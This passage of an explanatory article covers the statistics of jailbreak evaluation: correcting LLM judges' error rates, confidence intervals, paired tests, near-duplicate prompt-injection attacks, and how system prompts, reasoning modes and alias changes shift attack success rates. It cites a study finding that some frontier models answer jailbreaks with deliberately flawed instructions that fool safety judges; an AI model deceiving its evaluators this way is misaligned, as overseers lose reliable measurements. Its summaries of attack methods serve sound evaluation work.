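Reporting the judge's overall accuracy isn't enough, because a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true attack success rate of 50% and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second.

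Allowing more attempts makes false positives more damaging. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if every reply was safe and the judge's errors were independent, a judge with an FPR of 1% would still count about 39.5% of goals as achieved after 50 attempts at each. The formula above applies to single replies. If one success in 50 attempts counts as achieving a goal, the evaluator also has to check the judge's verdicts on whole goals.

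### Correcting the measured rate

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

The method comes from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. For March, (10.8 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2) gives 10%. For September, (12.1 − 8) ÷ (90 − 8) gives 5%.

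The evaluator needs separate error rates for each version. If she reused the March error rates in September, she would get 11.5% and still report a rise. For each version, people should label a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample must include replies the judge marked safe, because any successes it missed are among them. She then estimates the TPR from the replies people labeled as successes and the FPR from those they labeled safe.

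When the true rate is low, the labels on safe replies matter more than those on harmful ones. If the evaluator put the September FPR at 7% instead of 8%, the corrected rate would be 6.1% instead of 5%. A one-point error in the TPR would change it by less than a tenth of a point. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labelled replies of each kind, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two. In one of their examples, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, about 200 labels gave a margin of uncertainty just under ten points wide, which would be too wide to establish a five-point fall.

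*SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a safeguard for models that take audio input, publishes the counts needed for the calculation. Annotators who didn't know the judge's verdicts labelled 186 of 500 replies unsafe. The judge flagged 183 of those and 43 of the 314 safe replies, so its TPR was 98.4% and its FPR 13.7%. In total, it flagged 45.2% of the sample as unsafe, while the annotators found 37.2%.

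The paper concludes that its safeguard's benefit is, if anything, larger than measured, because the judge exaggerates risk. That follows if the judge makes the same errors with and without the safeguard, but this can't be checked from the pooled counts. If the safeguard changes how the model refuses, the judge's false positive rate may change too.

Correcting for a judge's errors can make a comparison worse when the error rates come from the wrong model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models on biology exam questions, where Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, and the margin of uncertainty excluded the true difference.

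Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but the estimated margin then ranged from about −64 to +53 points. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, so TPR − FPR was close to zero, and dividing by it magnified small errors. A different method starts from the human-labelled results and gives the judge less weight when it is unreliable. It got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler didn't test jailbreaks, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

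A company with a fixed limit for approving models can adjust the limit instead of the measured rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the adjusted limit as FPR + (TPR − FPR) × original limit. If the original limit were a true rate of 5%, the adjusted limit would be 6.4% with the March error rates and 12.1% with the September ones. A company that kept using 6.4% in September would reject the new version even though its true rate was exactly at the 5% limit.

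### Eight attacks under three judges

In an October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues showed how much the choice of judge can matter. They tested eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 harmful requests for each model. They judged the replies with keyword matching, a trained classifier, and Qwen3-30B. Qwen3-30B followed the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, a published jailbreak benchmark, which cover whether a reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

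| Attack, averaged over the three models | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Prompted Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive argument | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks under the first two judges and the least successful under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 replies that a scoring model had selected for Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a success, but the attacker learns nothing from it.

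No judge was consistently the strictest. The classifier rejected every reply to the story attack, while the prompted model accepted more than a third. So an evaluator can't convert one judge's rates into another's by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

The 2.7% may not be the true rate, because nobody had checked the prompted judge against human labels in this setting. The judge model had also helped to write or refine the prompts for two of the attacks. The three procedures differed in more than the judge. When an attack produced several replies to a request, keyword matching counted a success if any reply lacked a refusal phrase, whereas the classifier evaluated only the reply that the scoring model had picked.

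The judges also disagreed about plain requests. The earlier 50% success rate for Llama 2, after 100 unchanged attempts at each request, came from using the prompted model as the judge. Keyword matching counted a success on every request, and the classifier counted one on 80% of them, while one author's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. The attack settings also mattered, since the earlier reversal between the story and rewording attacks happened under a single judge.

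The models' ranking was more stable. Averaged over the eight attacks, Vicuna was the most vulnerable and Llama 2 the least under all three judges. But the gap between Qwen3 and Llama 2 was 29 points under keyword matching and 3 under the classifier, so the measured size of any improvement would depend heavily on the judge. The researchers ran the full experiment once and claim no statistical significance.

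### An unchanged judge on a new model

A judge's error rates depend on the replies it reads, so they can change even when its software and instructions don't. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which had a distinctive way of responding safely. Both a rule-based judge and GPT-4 often mistook these safe responses for harmful help, an error they rarely made with other models. The length of the replies may also affect error rates, and some language-model judges favour text from their own model.

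*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges against human labels on replies from four open-weight models. On a set balanced so that guessing would be right half the time, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of replies to plain harmful requests from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy also varied with the attack and the type of harm.

The labels show that the same judge can be more reliable on one model than on another. The figures don't show that judges are no better than chance in ordinary use, because people labeled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the easy refusals. For the same reason, the labels don't measure how many real successes that other judge missed.

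The study also compared attacks after multiplying each attack's measured rate by the share of flagged replies that people had confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured rate had the lowest adjusted rate. This attack generates many replies and picks the one that a judge rates most harmful, which gives it many chances to find a false positive.

Using several judges doesn't reliably solve this. For some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. If a new model's style misleads all of them in the same way, a majority vote will repeat the error.

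A judge may make more errors on more capable models. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found that some leading models respond to jailbreaks with instructions that sound harmful but contain deliberate flaws. Every popular jailbreak judge in the study counted these replies as successes, and the deception became more convincing as models became more capable. A new version of a model could therefore give attackers less usable help but have a higher attack success rate.

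### Replacing the judge

Evaluators can't always keep the same judge. *OneDayAgent* (2026), which presents a system for long agent tasks, used a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro to score a run in March. By July the developers no longer had access to that judge, so they rescored the stored run with its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The score fell from 80.39% to 77.27%, although the agent's output was unchanged. The new judge was generally stricter, for example in checking that files existed instead of accepting the agent's claim, but in a few cases it recognised partial successes that the old one had missed.

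The test wasn't about safety, but the same problem can affect a series of attack success rates. If the old judge scored the March replies and a new one scored the September replies, the difference between the two rates reflects both the change of model and the change of judge. The evaluator can separate these effects by having the new judge score the stored March replies. This is easier than rerunning an attack because it doesn't require access to the old model.

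A simple formula often can't convert one judge's success rate into another's. Suppose two judges each count 20 successes among the same 200 replies but agree on only 12 of them. Their rates match, but no formula applied to the totals can identify the replies they disagree about. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends first testing a new judge on a fixed set of stored examples from the same field. If the scores have all shifted in the same way, the evaluator can convert them. If the new judge ranks the examples differently, she should rescore the old replies. If it can no longer distinguish between the examples, she should withhold the result. The study also found that newer judges weren't consistently harsher or more lenient.

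Rankings sometimes stay the same when the judge changes. *MedEvoEval* (2026), a test of medical agents, rescored 2,520 saved outputs with two replacement judges, and the four models it compared kept the same order.

Rescoring old replies with the new judge makes more sense than scoring new replies with the old judge. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained on replies from stronger models scored older, weaker replies about as well as judges trained on the weaker ones. Their accuracy still dropped on the older replies, so rescoring doesn't guarantee equal errors on both versions. If the evaluator kept human-labelled replies from both versions, she can measure those errors by running the new judge on them, without new human labels.

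Sometimes a judge disappears or changes without warning. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, a provider withdrew one of the judges between the Portuguese and English parts. The researchers noticed because they had every judge mark the same 12 essays at intervals, mainly to catch unannounced changes to the model behind an alias. They kept the judge's completed Portuguese results and left its English ones blank, because they had decided in advance not to use substitutes.

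Recording the judge's name isn't always enough. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) warns that a provider can change the system behind a fixed name, and that users may be unable to tell unless each reply carries an identifying code. The same judge model can also give different scores under stricter instructions. *Who Drifted* (2026) used both a stricter prompt and a smaller judge model to test a method for telling whether the judge or the tested system caused a change in scores.

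An open-weight judge avoids some of these problems, because the evaluator can keep a copy. Using one also avoids account suspensions, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* says often happened when its researchers submitted harmful material to closed models. Closed judges may also refuse to judge some replies. In *Who Drifted*, a content filter blocked three of about 1,500 replies in a general quality test, and the share would probably be higher for successful jailbreaks. The evaluator should count blocked replies separately, since treating them as safe would lower the measured attack success rate.

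### The limits of human labels

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but labellers can define a successful attack differently. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its malicious code wouldn't run. Huang and colleagues counted only complete answers to the original question. A partial set of instructions could therefore count as a success in the first study and a failure in the second, and the same judge would have different error rates against the two sets of labels.

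Careful checks can reduce inconsistency among labellers. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, contractors had to pass a ten-example quiz. The researchers also reviewed 90 of their assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-safe decisions. But the correction formula doesn't allow for the remaining mistakes. Lee and colleagues assume that the labellers agree or settle their differences by a fixed rule.

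Labellers can also agree and be wrong when they lack the knowledge to judge the content. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that non-experts couldn't tell whether a chemical recipe from a leading model would work. If labellers accept a convincing fake that the automated judge also accepted, the measured FPR will be lower than the true one. The evaluator therefore needs experts to label at least a sample of the responses to technical requests.

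A human panel's standards can also change between measurements. New members may be stricter, or the old ones may have become used to harmful material. When the panel labels the September replies, the evaluator can mix in some from March without saying which are which. If the panel now labels the March replies differently, she should have both sets labelled again before calculating the judge's error rates.

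## Whether the difference exceeds sampling error

Even if the judge makes no mistakes and the two rates measure the same quantity, the fall from 10% in March to 6% in September could be due to chance. The 200 prompts are only a sample of those an attacker might use, and a model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The method behind a 95% interval would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. For a rate p measured on n independent prompts, the textbook formula is:

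95% interval ≈ p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error. For March it is 2.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from 5.8% to 14.2%. The September interval runs from 2.7% to 9.3%. The intervals overlap, but determining whether the model changed requires a test of the difference between the two rates.

The formula works poorly for small tests and for rates near zero. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The simulated rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, but attack success rates are often close to zero, where the formula does worse. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of no successes, and the formula then gives an interval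 from 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which still gives reasonable results near zero. The Wilson interval for March is 6.6% to 14.9%.

### No successes in 100 attempts

A model can be vulnerable even if no attack in the test succeeds. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. For 0 successes in 100 attempts, solving (1 − p)^100 = 0.05 gives a bound of about 2.95%. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of attempts, which gives 3% here.

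Doctors face the same problem with complications that haven't occurred yet. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic 1983 warning that seeing no events doesn't mean there is no risk.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the bounds for public test sets. If a model gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its attack success rate is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the largest set the paper reviews, the bound is 0.14%. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would still get a perfect result on the 520-prompt set 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

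Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on each of four leading models. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If the 1,000 were a fair sample, up to 0.3% of all combinations could still be universal. The researchers estimate that there are over 100 million possible combinations, so 0.3% would be about 300,000 jailbreaks. This bound applies only to attacks like those in the sample, so it doesn't cover adaptive attacks, which the researchers left out.

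### Running both versions on the same prompts

Suppose an evaluator runs 500 attack prompts on each of two versions of a model. 50 prompts succeed on the old version and 35 on the new one, so the attack success rate falls from 10% to 7%.

| | Succeeds on new version | Fails on new version |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on old version | 20 | 30 |
| Fails on old version | 15 | 435 |

If she treats the results as two separate samples, the p-value is about 0.09. This is the probability of a difference at least this large if both versions had the same true rate. By the usual 5% standard, she couldn't rule out chance.

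McNemar's test uses the fact that both versions faced the same prompts. It ignores the 455 prompts with the same result on both and looks at the 45 that changed. If the versions were equally vulnerable, those 45 should split about evenly between the two directions. With b prompts that succeed only on the old version and c only on the new, the test statistic is:

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (30 − 15)² ÷ 45 = 5.0

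This gives a p-value of about 0.025 and narrows the 95% interval for the fall from between −0.5 and 6.5 points to between 0.4 and 5.6 points.

Pairing the two versions' results on each prompt reduces the sampling error of the difference between them. Some prompts are hard for both versions to resist and others are easy for both, and this shared variation cancels out when the results are subtracted. Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that pairing improves precision without extra questions, and that the improvement is larger when the two models' scores are more strongly correlated across questions.

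In the test with 200 prompts, 11 stopped working between March and September and three started to. Treated as separate samples, the results give a p-value of 0.14. McNemar's formula gives 0.03, but it is an approximation and unreliable with only 14 changed prompts. The exact version of the test gives 0.057. The evaluator should therefore choose her test before she sees the results, or she may be tempted to pick the one that gives the answer she wants. (For the 500 prompts, the exact version gives 0.036.)

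*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) uses the exact test to compare two variants of the same 100 attack prompts under one safeguard. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, one attack's success rate was 52% with the first variant and 28% with the second. Treated as separate samples, those figures would give a p-value of about 0.0005, but the paired test gave 0.000003.

A paired test needs the result for every prompt on both versions, so published averages aren't enough. Missing replies also reduce the sample. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) used McNemar's test to compare the safety of seven models, but content filters blocked many requests, and only 637 of the 1,377 prompts were completed by all seven. The researchers ran the comparison both with the filters counted and on those 637 prompts alone.

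### How many prompts a test needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when there is one. For two independent samples, 80% power at the 5% significance level requires this many prompts for each version:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

A three-point rise is a realistic target for detection, since the networking company Cisco uses three points as a threshold for holding a release. To detect a rise from 5% to 8%, the evaluator needs roughly 1,050 prompts for each version. With 200, she would detect it only about 23% of the time. Running the same prompts on both versions reduces the number she needs. If 2% of prompts succeed only on the old version and 5% only on the new, about 600 prompts would be enough.

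A small test that finds no significant rise in attack success rate is weak evidence that the new version is as safe as the old one. An evaluator who wants to show that it is as safe can decide in advance how large a rise she would accept, such as two percentage points, and check that the whole confidence interval for the change lies below that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets its limits in advance.

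### The same prompt, sent again

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next try. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured the effect of this randomness in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each from 20 open-weight models. A language-model judge scored every reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful).

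For most prompts, all ten replies got the same score. But for nearly one prompt in five, the scores included both 0 and 1, the lowest and highest possible. For about a quarter, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was at least 0.75. Some of this variation may come from the judge, but a single reply doesn't reliably show how a model handles such a prompt.

Because of this randomness, two runs of the same model can give different results. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, warns that this difference can be larger than the reported gap between two models. The evaluator can check for this by running the old version twice and counting the prompts whose result changes. In the earlier example, some of the 15 prompts that succeeded only on the new version may have done so by chance.

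Collecting several replies per prompt and averaging them reduces the noise. Miller separates the variance of a measured rate into two parts:

variance = (variation between prompts + variation between replies ÷ K) ÷ n

Here K is the number of replies to each prompt. Extra replies shrink only the second part of the variance. In Miller's example, where the probability of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, four replies per question halve the variance, but no number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds. In another of his examples, with 198 questions and paired results, going from one reply per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

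Counting every reply as a separate observation would exaggerate the precision. Suppose 20 of the 200 prompts always succeed and the rest never do. Ten replies to each prompt give 200 successes in 2,000, and the textbook interval shrinks to 10% plus or minus 1.3 points. But the extra replies add no information about other prompts, so the correct margin is still 4.2 points. For a developer who cares only about the stored prompts, only the variation between replies matters.

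Lowering the temperature makes replies less random, but Miller advises against doing it for that purpose because it changes the model's behaviour and can shift the average success rate. It can also make the result noisier, by turning prompts that sometimes work into prompts that always work or never work.

### Near-duplicate attacks

Ten rewordings of one attack tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than ten different attacks. If a set consists of groups of m similar prompts, and results within a group have a correlation of r, the effective sample size is roughly:

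effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 500 prompts in groups of ten rewordings and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the effective sample is about 91 prompts. The correct confidence interval is more than twice as wide as one that assumes the prompts are independent. If the rewordings in each group always succeed or fail together, the effective sample is 50, and observing no successes would put the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 6% instead of 0.6%.

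Automated attackers can produce large numbers of near-duplicate attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two programs that learn to write prompt injections, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Against a small Qwen model, PISmith broke 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282.

The researchers suspected that both programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, were reusing a few strategies in new wording. They had a language model describe how each injection worked, reduced the descriptions to a list of recurring strategies, and scored how well the list explained attacks from a separate collection. If a program had kept finding new strategies relevant to those attacks, its score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off early at about 0.20 out of 1, and PISmith's stalled or fell after the first two of nine checks.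 A third program, rewarded for finding new strategies, reached about 0.60. The scores depend on a language model's ratings and on one outside collection, so they are indirect evidence of repetition.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports a more striking result from the same research, that PISmith's larger collection gave a weaker defence than RL-Hammer's. The researchers retrained the Qwen model on each collection and tested it with three new attacks. The most successful attack hijacked 19 of 40 tasks after training on PISmith's collection, compared with 11 after training on RL-Hammer's. Treated as separate samples, those counts give a p-value of about 0.07. PISmith's collection also did worse in two of the three other comparisons, but only by one or two tasks out of 40. The claim therefore needs a bigger test.

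An evaluator can allow for similar prompts by grouping them and calculating a clustered standard error, which treats each group as the independent unit. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Bowyer and colleagues found that even clustered confidence intervals were too narrow when the sample was small, and that a Bayesian model of the groups did better. There can be far fewer groups than attempts. In their GPT-3.5 comparison, Shen and colleagues made 107,250 attempts per run, but their 55 main jailbreak prompts came from only 11 groups.

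The MLCommons benchmark also reuses its 24 requests per hazard, so replies to different attacks aren't independent either.

When Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of finding a jailbreak, they make a similar adjustment by discounting jailbreaks that share techniques. If ten equally effective jailbreaks each overlap by half with all the others, their formula counts them as fewer than two distinct jailbreaks.

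### Testing many categories at once

An evaluator who compares two versions in 11 hazard categories, each at the 5% level, has a 43% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing has changed and the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each category would need a p-value below 0.0045. The paired result of 0.025 would be significant as a single planned test, but not as the smallest p-value of 11. The number of tests grows quickly when every model is compared with every other. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten models, or 45 pairs, and therefore uses a threshold of 0.0011.

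The Holm correction also limits false alarms but is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni threshold, then relaxes the threshold step by step for the others. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) used it in a study of coding teams of AI agents. In one comparison, a team with a saboteur did better than one without (p = 0.021), but the difference was not statistically significant after the correction.

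*PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how models adapt to a user's state, recorded six safety failures in 72 cases under one policy and one in 72 without it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.116, or 0.579 after the Holm correction). The interval for the increase ran from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points, so the result is consistent with both no effect and a large one.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real changes harder to detect, which is a serious problem when a missed rise could mean the model gives more help with weapons. The evaluator can name the most important categories in advance, formally test only those, and treat a rise in any other category as a reason to retest it with new prompts.

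Choosing the most successful of several attack settings creates a similar problem. Suppose ten settings all have a true success rate of 10%, and an evaluator tries each on a separate sample of 200 prompts. The highest of the ten measured rates will average about 13%. If she uses that figure as her baseline, the next version of the model will probably look safer even if nothing has changed. Maple and colleagues avoid this by choosing attack settings on development prompts that they leave out of the final results. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* proposes reporting the gap between the highest rate and the average across all settings tested.

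### What an interval leaves out

A confidence interval covers only sampling error, and a larger sample doesn't remove other errors. If the judge mistakes a new version's safe explanations for harmful help, as in the earlier example, testing 100,000 independent replies from each version would only make the false rise in attack success rate highly significant.

The interval also doesn't account for new attacks. Running the existing attacks more times on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have measured their success rates more precisely, but would not have shown how much more often CAISI's new attack would succeed.

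The interval also applies only to the settings tested. A customer who uses a model with extended reasoning off needs an attack success rate measured with it off, even if the interval for the rate with it on is narrow.

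## Whether the model tested is the system in use

Evaluators usually report an attack success rate under a model's name, but the rate depends on the whole deployment, not just the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The system prompt, sampling settings and filters all affect the rate, as does a reasoning mode, which lets the model work through a request before answering. Tools that read web pages or emails give attackers more places to hide instructions. The rate can also differ between companies that run the same open-weight model, because they may store its weights at different precision or add different default instructions.

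Updating the safeguards can lower the attack success rate more than upgrading the model. In a browser test by Anthropic, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. The attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 13.8% without safeguards, 10.8% with the old ones and 1.9% with improved ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 8.0%, 7.6% and 1.4%. Starting from Sonnet with the old safeguards, switching to Opus would have lowered the rate by 3.2 percentage points, and updating the safeguards would have lowered it by 8.9.

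If the attacks stay the same, a filter's effect is simple to calculate:

product's rate = model's rate × share of successful attacks that pass the filter

If attacks succeed against the bare model 10% of the time and the filter misses a fifth of those, the attack success rate for the product is 2%. A second filter that also misses a fifth would reduce the rate to 0.4% if the two filters' mistakes were unrelated, but the rate would stay at 2% if both missed the same attacks.

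Filters can also change which attack is the most dangerous. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared jailbreak methods on models with and without eight external safeguards, mostly filters. With all eight in place, the most successful method fell from an average success rate of 85% to zero. A method that splits the request into fragments fell only from 62% to 34%. An evaluator who tested only the first method on the unprotected models would have missed the main threat to the protected ones. The zero is also weaker evidence if the attacker can adapt to the filters, as Nasr and colleagues showed.

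### The same attack under different system prompts

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested whether an ordinary system prompt can change a model's attack success rate. They define an operational state as the condition that earlier instructions and conversation put a model in. They created five states with system prompts that gave the model a personality, one for each trait (such as conscientiousness or extraversion) in a standard psychological framework. None of the prompts mentioned safety.

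The experiment used seven open-weight models and three automated attacks. Each attack first produced its prompts against a model in its default state. The model then received those same prompts in all six states, at temperature zero to remove sampling randomness. GPT-4 judged the replies.

One attack on Llama 2-7B succeeded 2% of the time in the model's default state and 58% of the time with the conscientious personality. The same personality raised the success rate of a second attack by four points and did not raise that of the third. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a rate of 54% under one attack in its default state, and one of the personalities lowered it to 2%. No personality was safer or more dangerous in general, so an operator can't solve the problem by choosing a cautious-sounding one.

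In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality had a higher attack success rate than the default. This count is weak evidence that the system prompt matters, because if the default were just one of six interchangeable states, another state would have the highest rate about five times in six, or in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations, ignoring ties. The size of the changes is much better evidence.

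Plain harmful requests never succeeded in any state, so a test without attacks would have shown no difference between the system prompts. Park and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Earlier research had linked one direction in these activations to refusal. The system prompts shifted the activations along a similar direction, and the activations' position along it strongly predicted whether an attack would succeed.

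Personality prompts are an artificial test, and the models are small and mostly old. But Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts of the kind that users share online. These changed the attack success rate from its default of 14% by between −10 and +50 percentage points. A company that writes its own system prompt should therefore measure the rate with that prompt in place and let the attacker adapt to the prompt, because a low rate may only mean that attacks built for the default state don't transfer.

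### Reasoning modes and longer conversations

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, tested 15 proprietary models with 2,006 single prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker can adapt over a conversation. Changing one setting on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, by enabling reasoning, cut the success rate of these attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%.

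| Model | Single-turn rate | Multi-turn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Grok's 45-point fall is too large to be chance. Cisco counted nearly five attacks per conversation, and attacks in the same conversation may succeed or fail together. But even if each of the roughly 97 conversations per model counted only once, the margin of error would be about 12 points. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, reasoning is off by default, so customers who never changed the setting had the more vulnerable version.

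In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 without added safeguards, reasoning more than halved the share of attack attempts that succeeded in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in browser use. Averaging results across settings can hide such differences. Anthropic's refusal rates for malicious computer-use tasks average results with and without reasoning for its Opus and Sonnet models but include only results with reasoning for Mythos 5, so a customer who compares Mythos 5 with the other models is also comparing different settings.

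Single-turn and multi-turn tests also ranked the models differently. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-turn attack success rate. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate, although its single-turn rate was about the same as that of Grok without reasoning. A company whose product allows long conversations could choose the wrong model if it relied on single-turn results.

Conley and Chang propose three rules for releases:

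- Publish the attack success rate for each of five multi-turn strategies with every release.
- Consider holding a release if the rate rises by more than 3 points for any of the three most successful attack procedures or the three types of content where attacks succeed most.
- Review a model manually if its single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points in either direction.

The 3-point threshold was chosen because the widest margin of error for any model's single-turn rate was 2.1 points. But that margin is for all 2,006 prompts, and the rule is applied to much smaller groups. With 200 separate prompts per release and a rate of 30%, the margin for the difference between two releases would be about 9 points, so many alarms would be due to chance. Running the same prompts on both releases would reduce that margin.

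The 15-point rule flags eight of the 15 models, including Nova 2 Lite, which resisted multi-turn attacks best. It doesn't flag Claude Opus 4.5, whose rate rose fivefold. The rule is therefore useful for finding models that need both kinds of test, but not for deciding which ones are unsafe.

Cisco sells security products for AI, so it benefits if customers think models need outside protection. It also deliberately included many prompts that are known to work, so the rates don't show how often real attacks succeed. Cisco tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product might have. Its figures can help a developer choose a model and its settings, but the developer still has to test the finished product.

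### When an alias moves

The weekly tests by Liu and colleagues detected when OpenAI moved the GPT-3.5 alias from the June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 one, but they didn't include jailbreaks. *JailbreakRadar*, by Chu and colleagues, tested jailbreaks every two weeks against the aliases for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using methods that need no access to a model's internals.

Attack success rates on GPT-3.5 fell for all methods but one on 16 February 2024, when its alias switched to a different snapshot. Prompts copied from the web became much less effective, as did most methods that disguise a request by encoding or translating it. Three automated methods that keep revising their prompts remained fairly effective. GPT-4's alias stayed on its June 2023 snapshot, and its rates barely changed.

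This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that the January snapshot was weaker than the November 2023 one, because the alias had skipped the November snapshot. Users of the alias stayed on the June snapshot for months after November's appeared. Shen and colleagues had found the November snapshot far more resistant, so an alias user who relied on its rate would have thought the system much safer than it was.

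Recording which snapshot answered each request would have prevented that mistake. It would also have split the fortnightly results into two series, one for each GPT-3.5 snapshot, so nobody could have read the February fall as gradual improvement.

Chu and colleagues saw small changes after February too, and suggest that OpenAI may have kept updating the model without saying so. A log would have recorded the same snapshot throughout, ruling out an announced switch but not a silent change. Some of the changes could also be due to chance, since the margins on their main GPT-3.5 results ranged from 1 to 5 points. GPT-4 was also the judge, so any unannounced change to it could have affected the measured rates for both models.

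An evaluator can narrow down the cause of a change in attack success rate by testing the alias and a fixed snapshot side by side. If only the alias's rate changes, the provider has probably pointed the alias to a different snapshot. If both rates change together, she should check the judge and her own software first. The log should also record the system prompt, settings, host and filter versions where she can find them, since Anthropic's improved safeguards lowered the rate without a change of snapshot.

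### Testing whether the model is still the same

When a provider doesn't disclose which snapshot it is serving, an evaluator can use statistical tests to check whether the interface still gives the same kind of replies. She saves many replies to a fixed set of prompts when she measures her baseline. Later she sends the same prompts with the same settings and compares the two sets of replies. Individual replies will differ because of random sampling, so she tests whether their distribution has changed.

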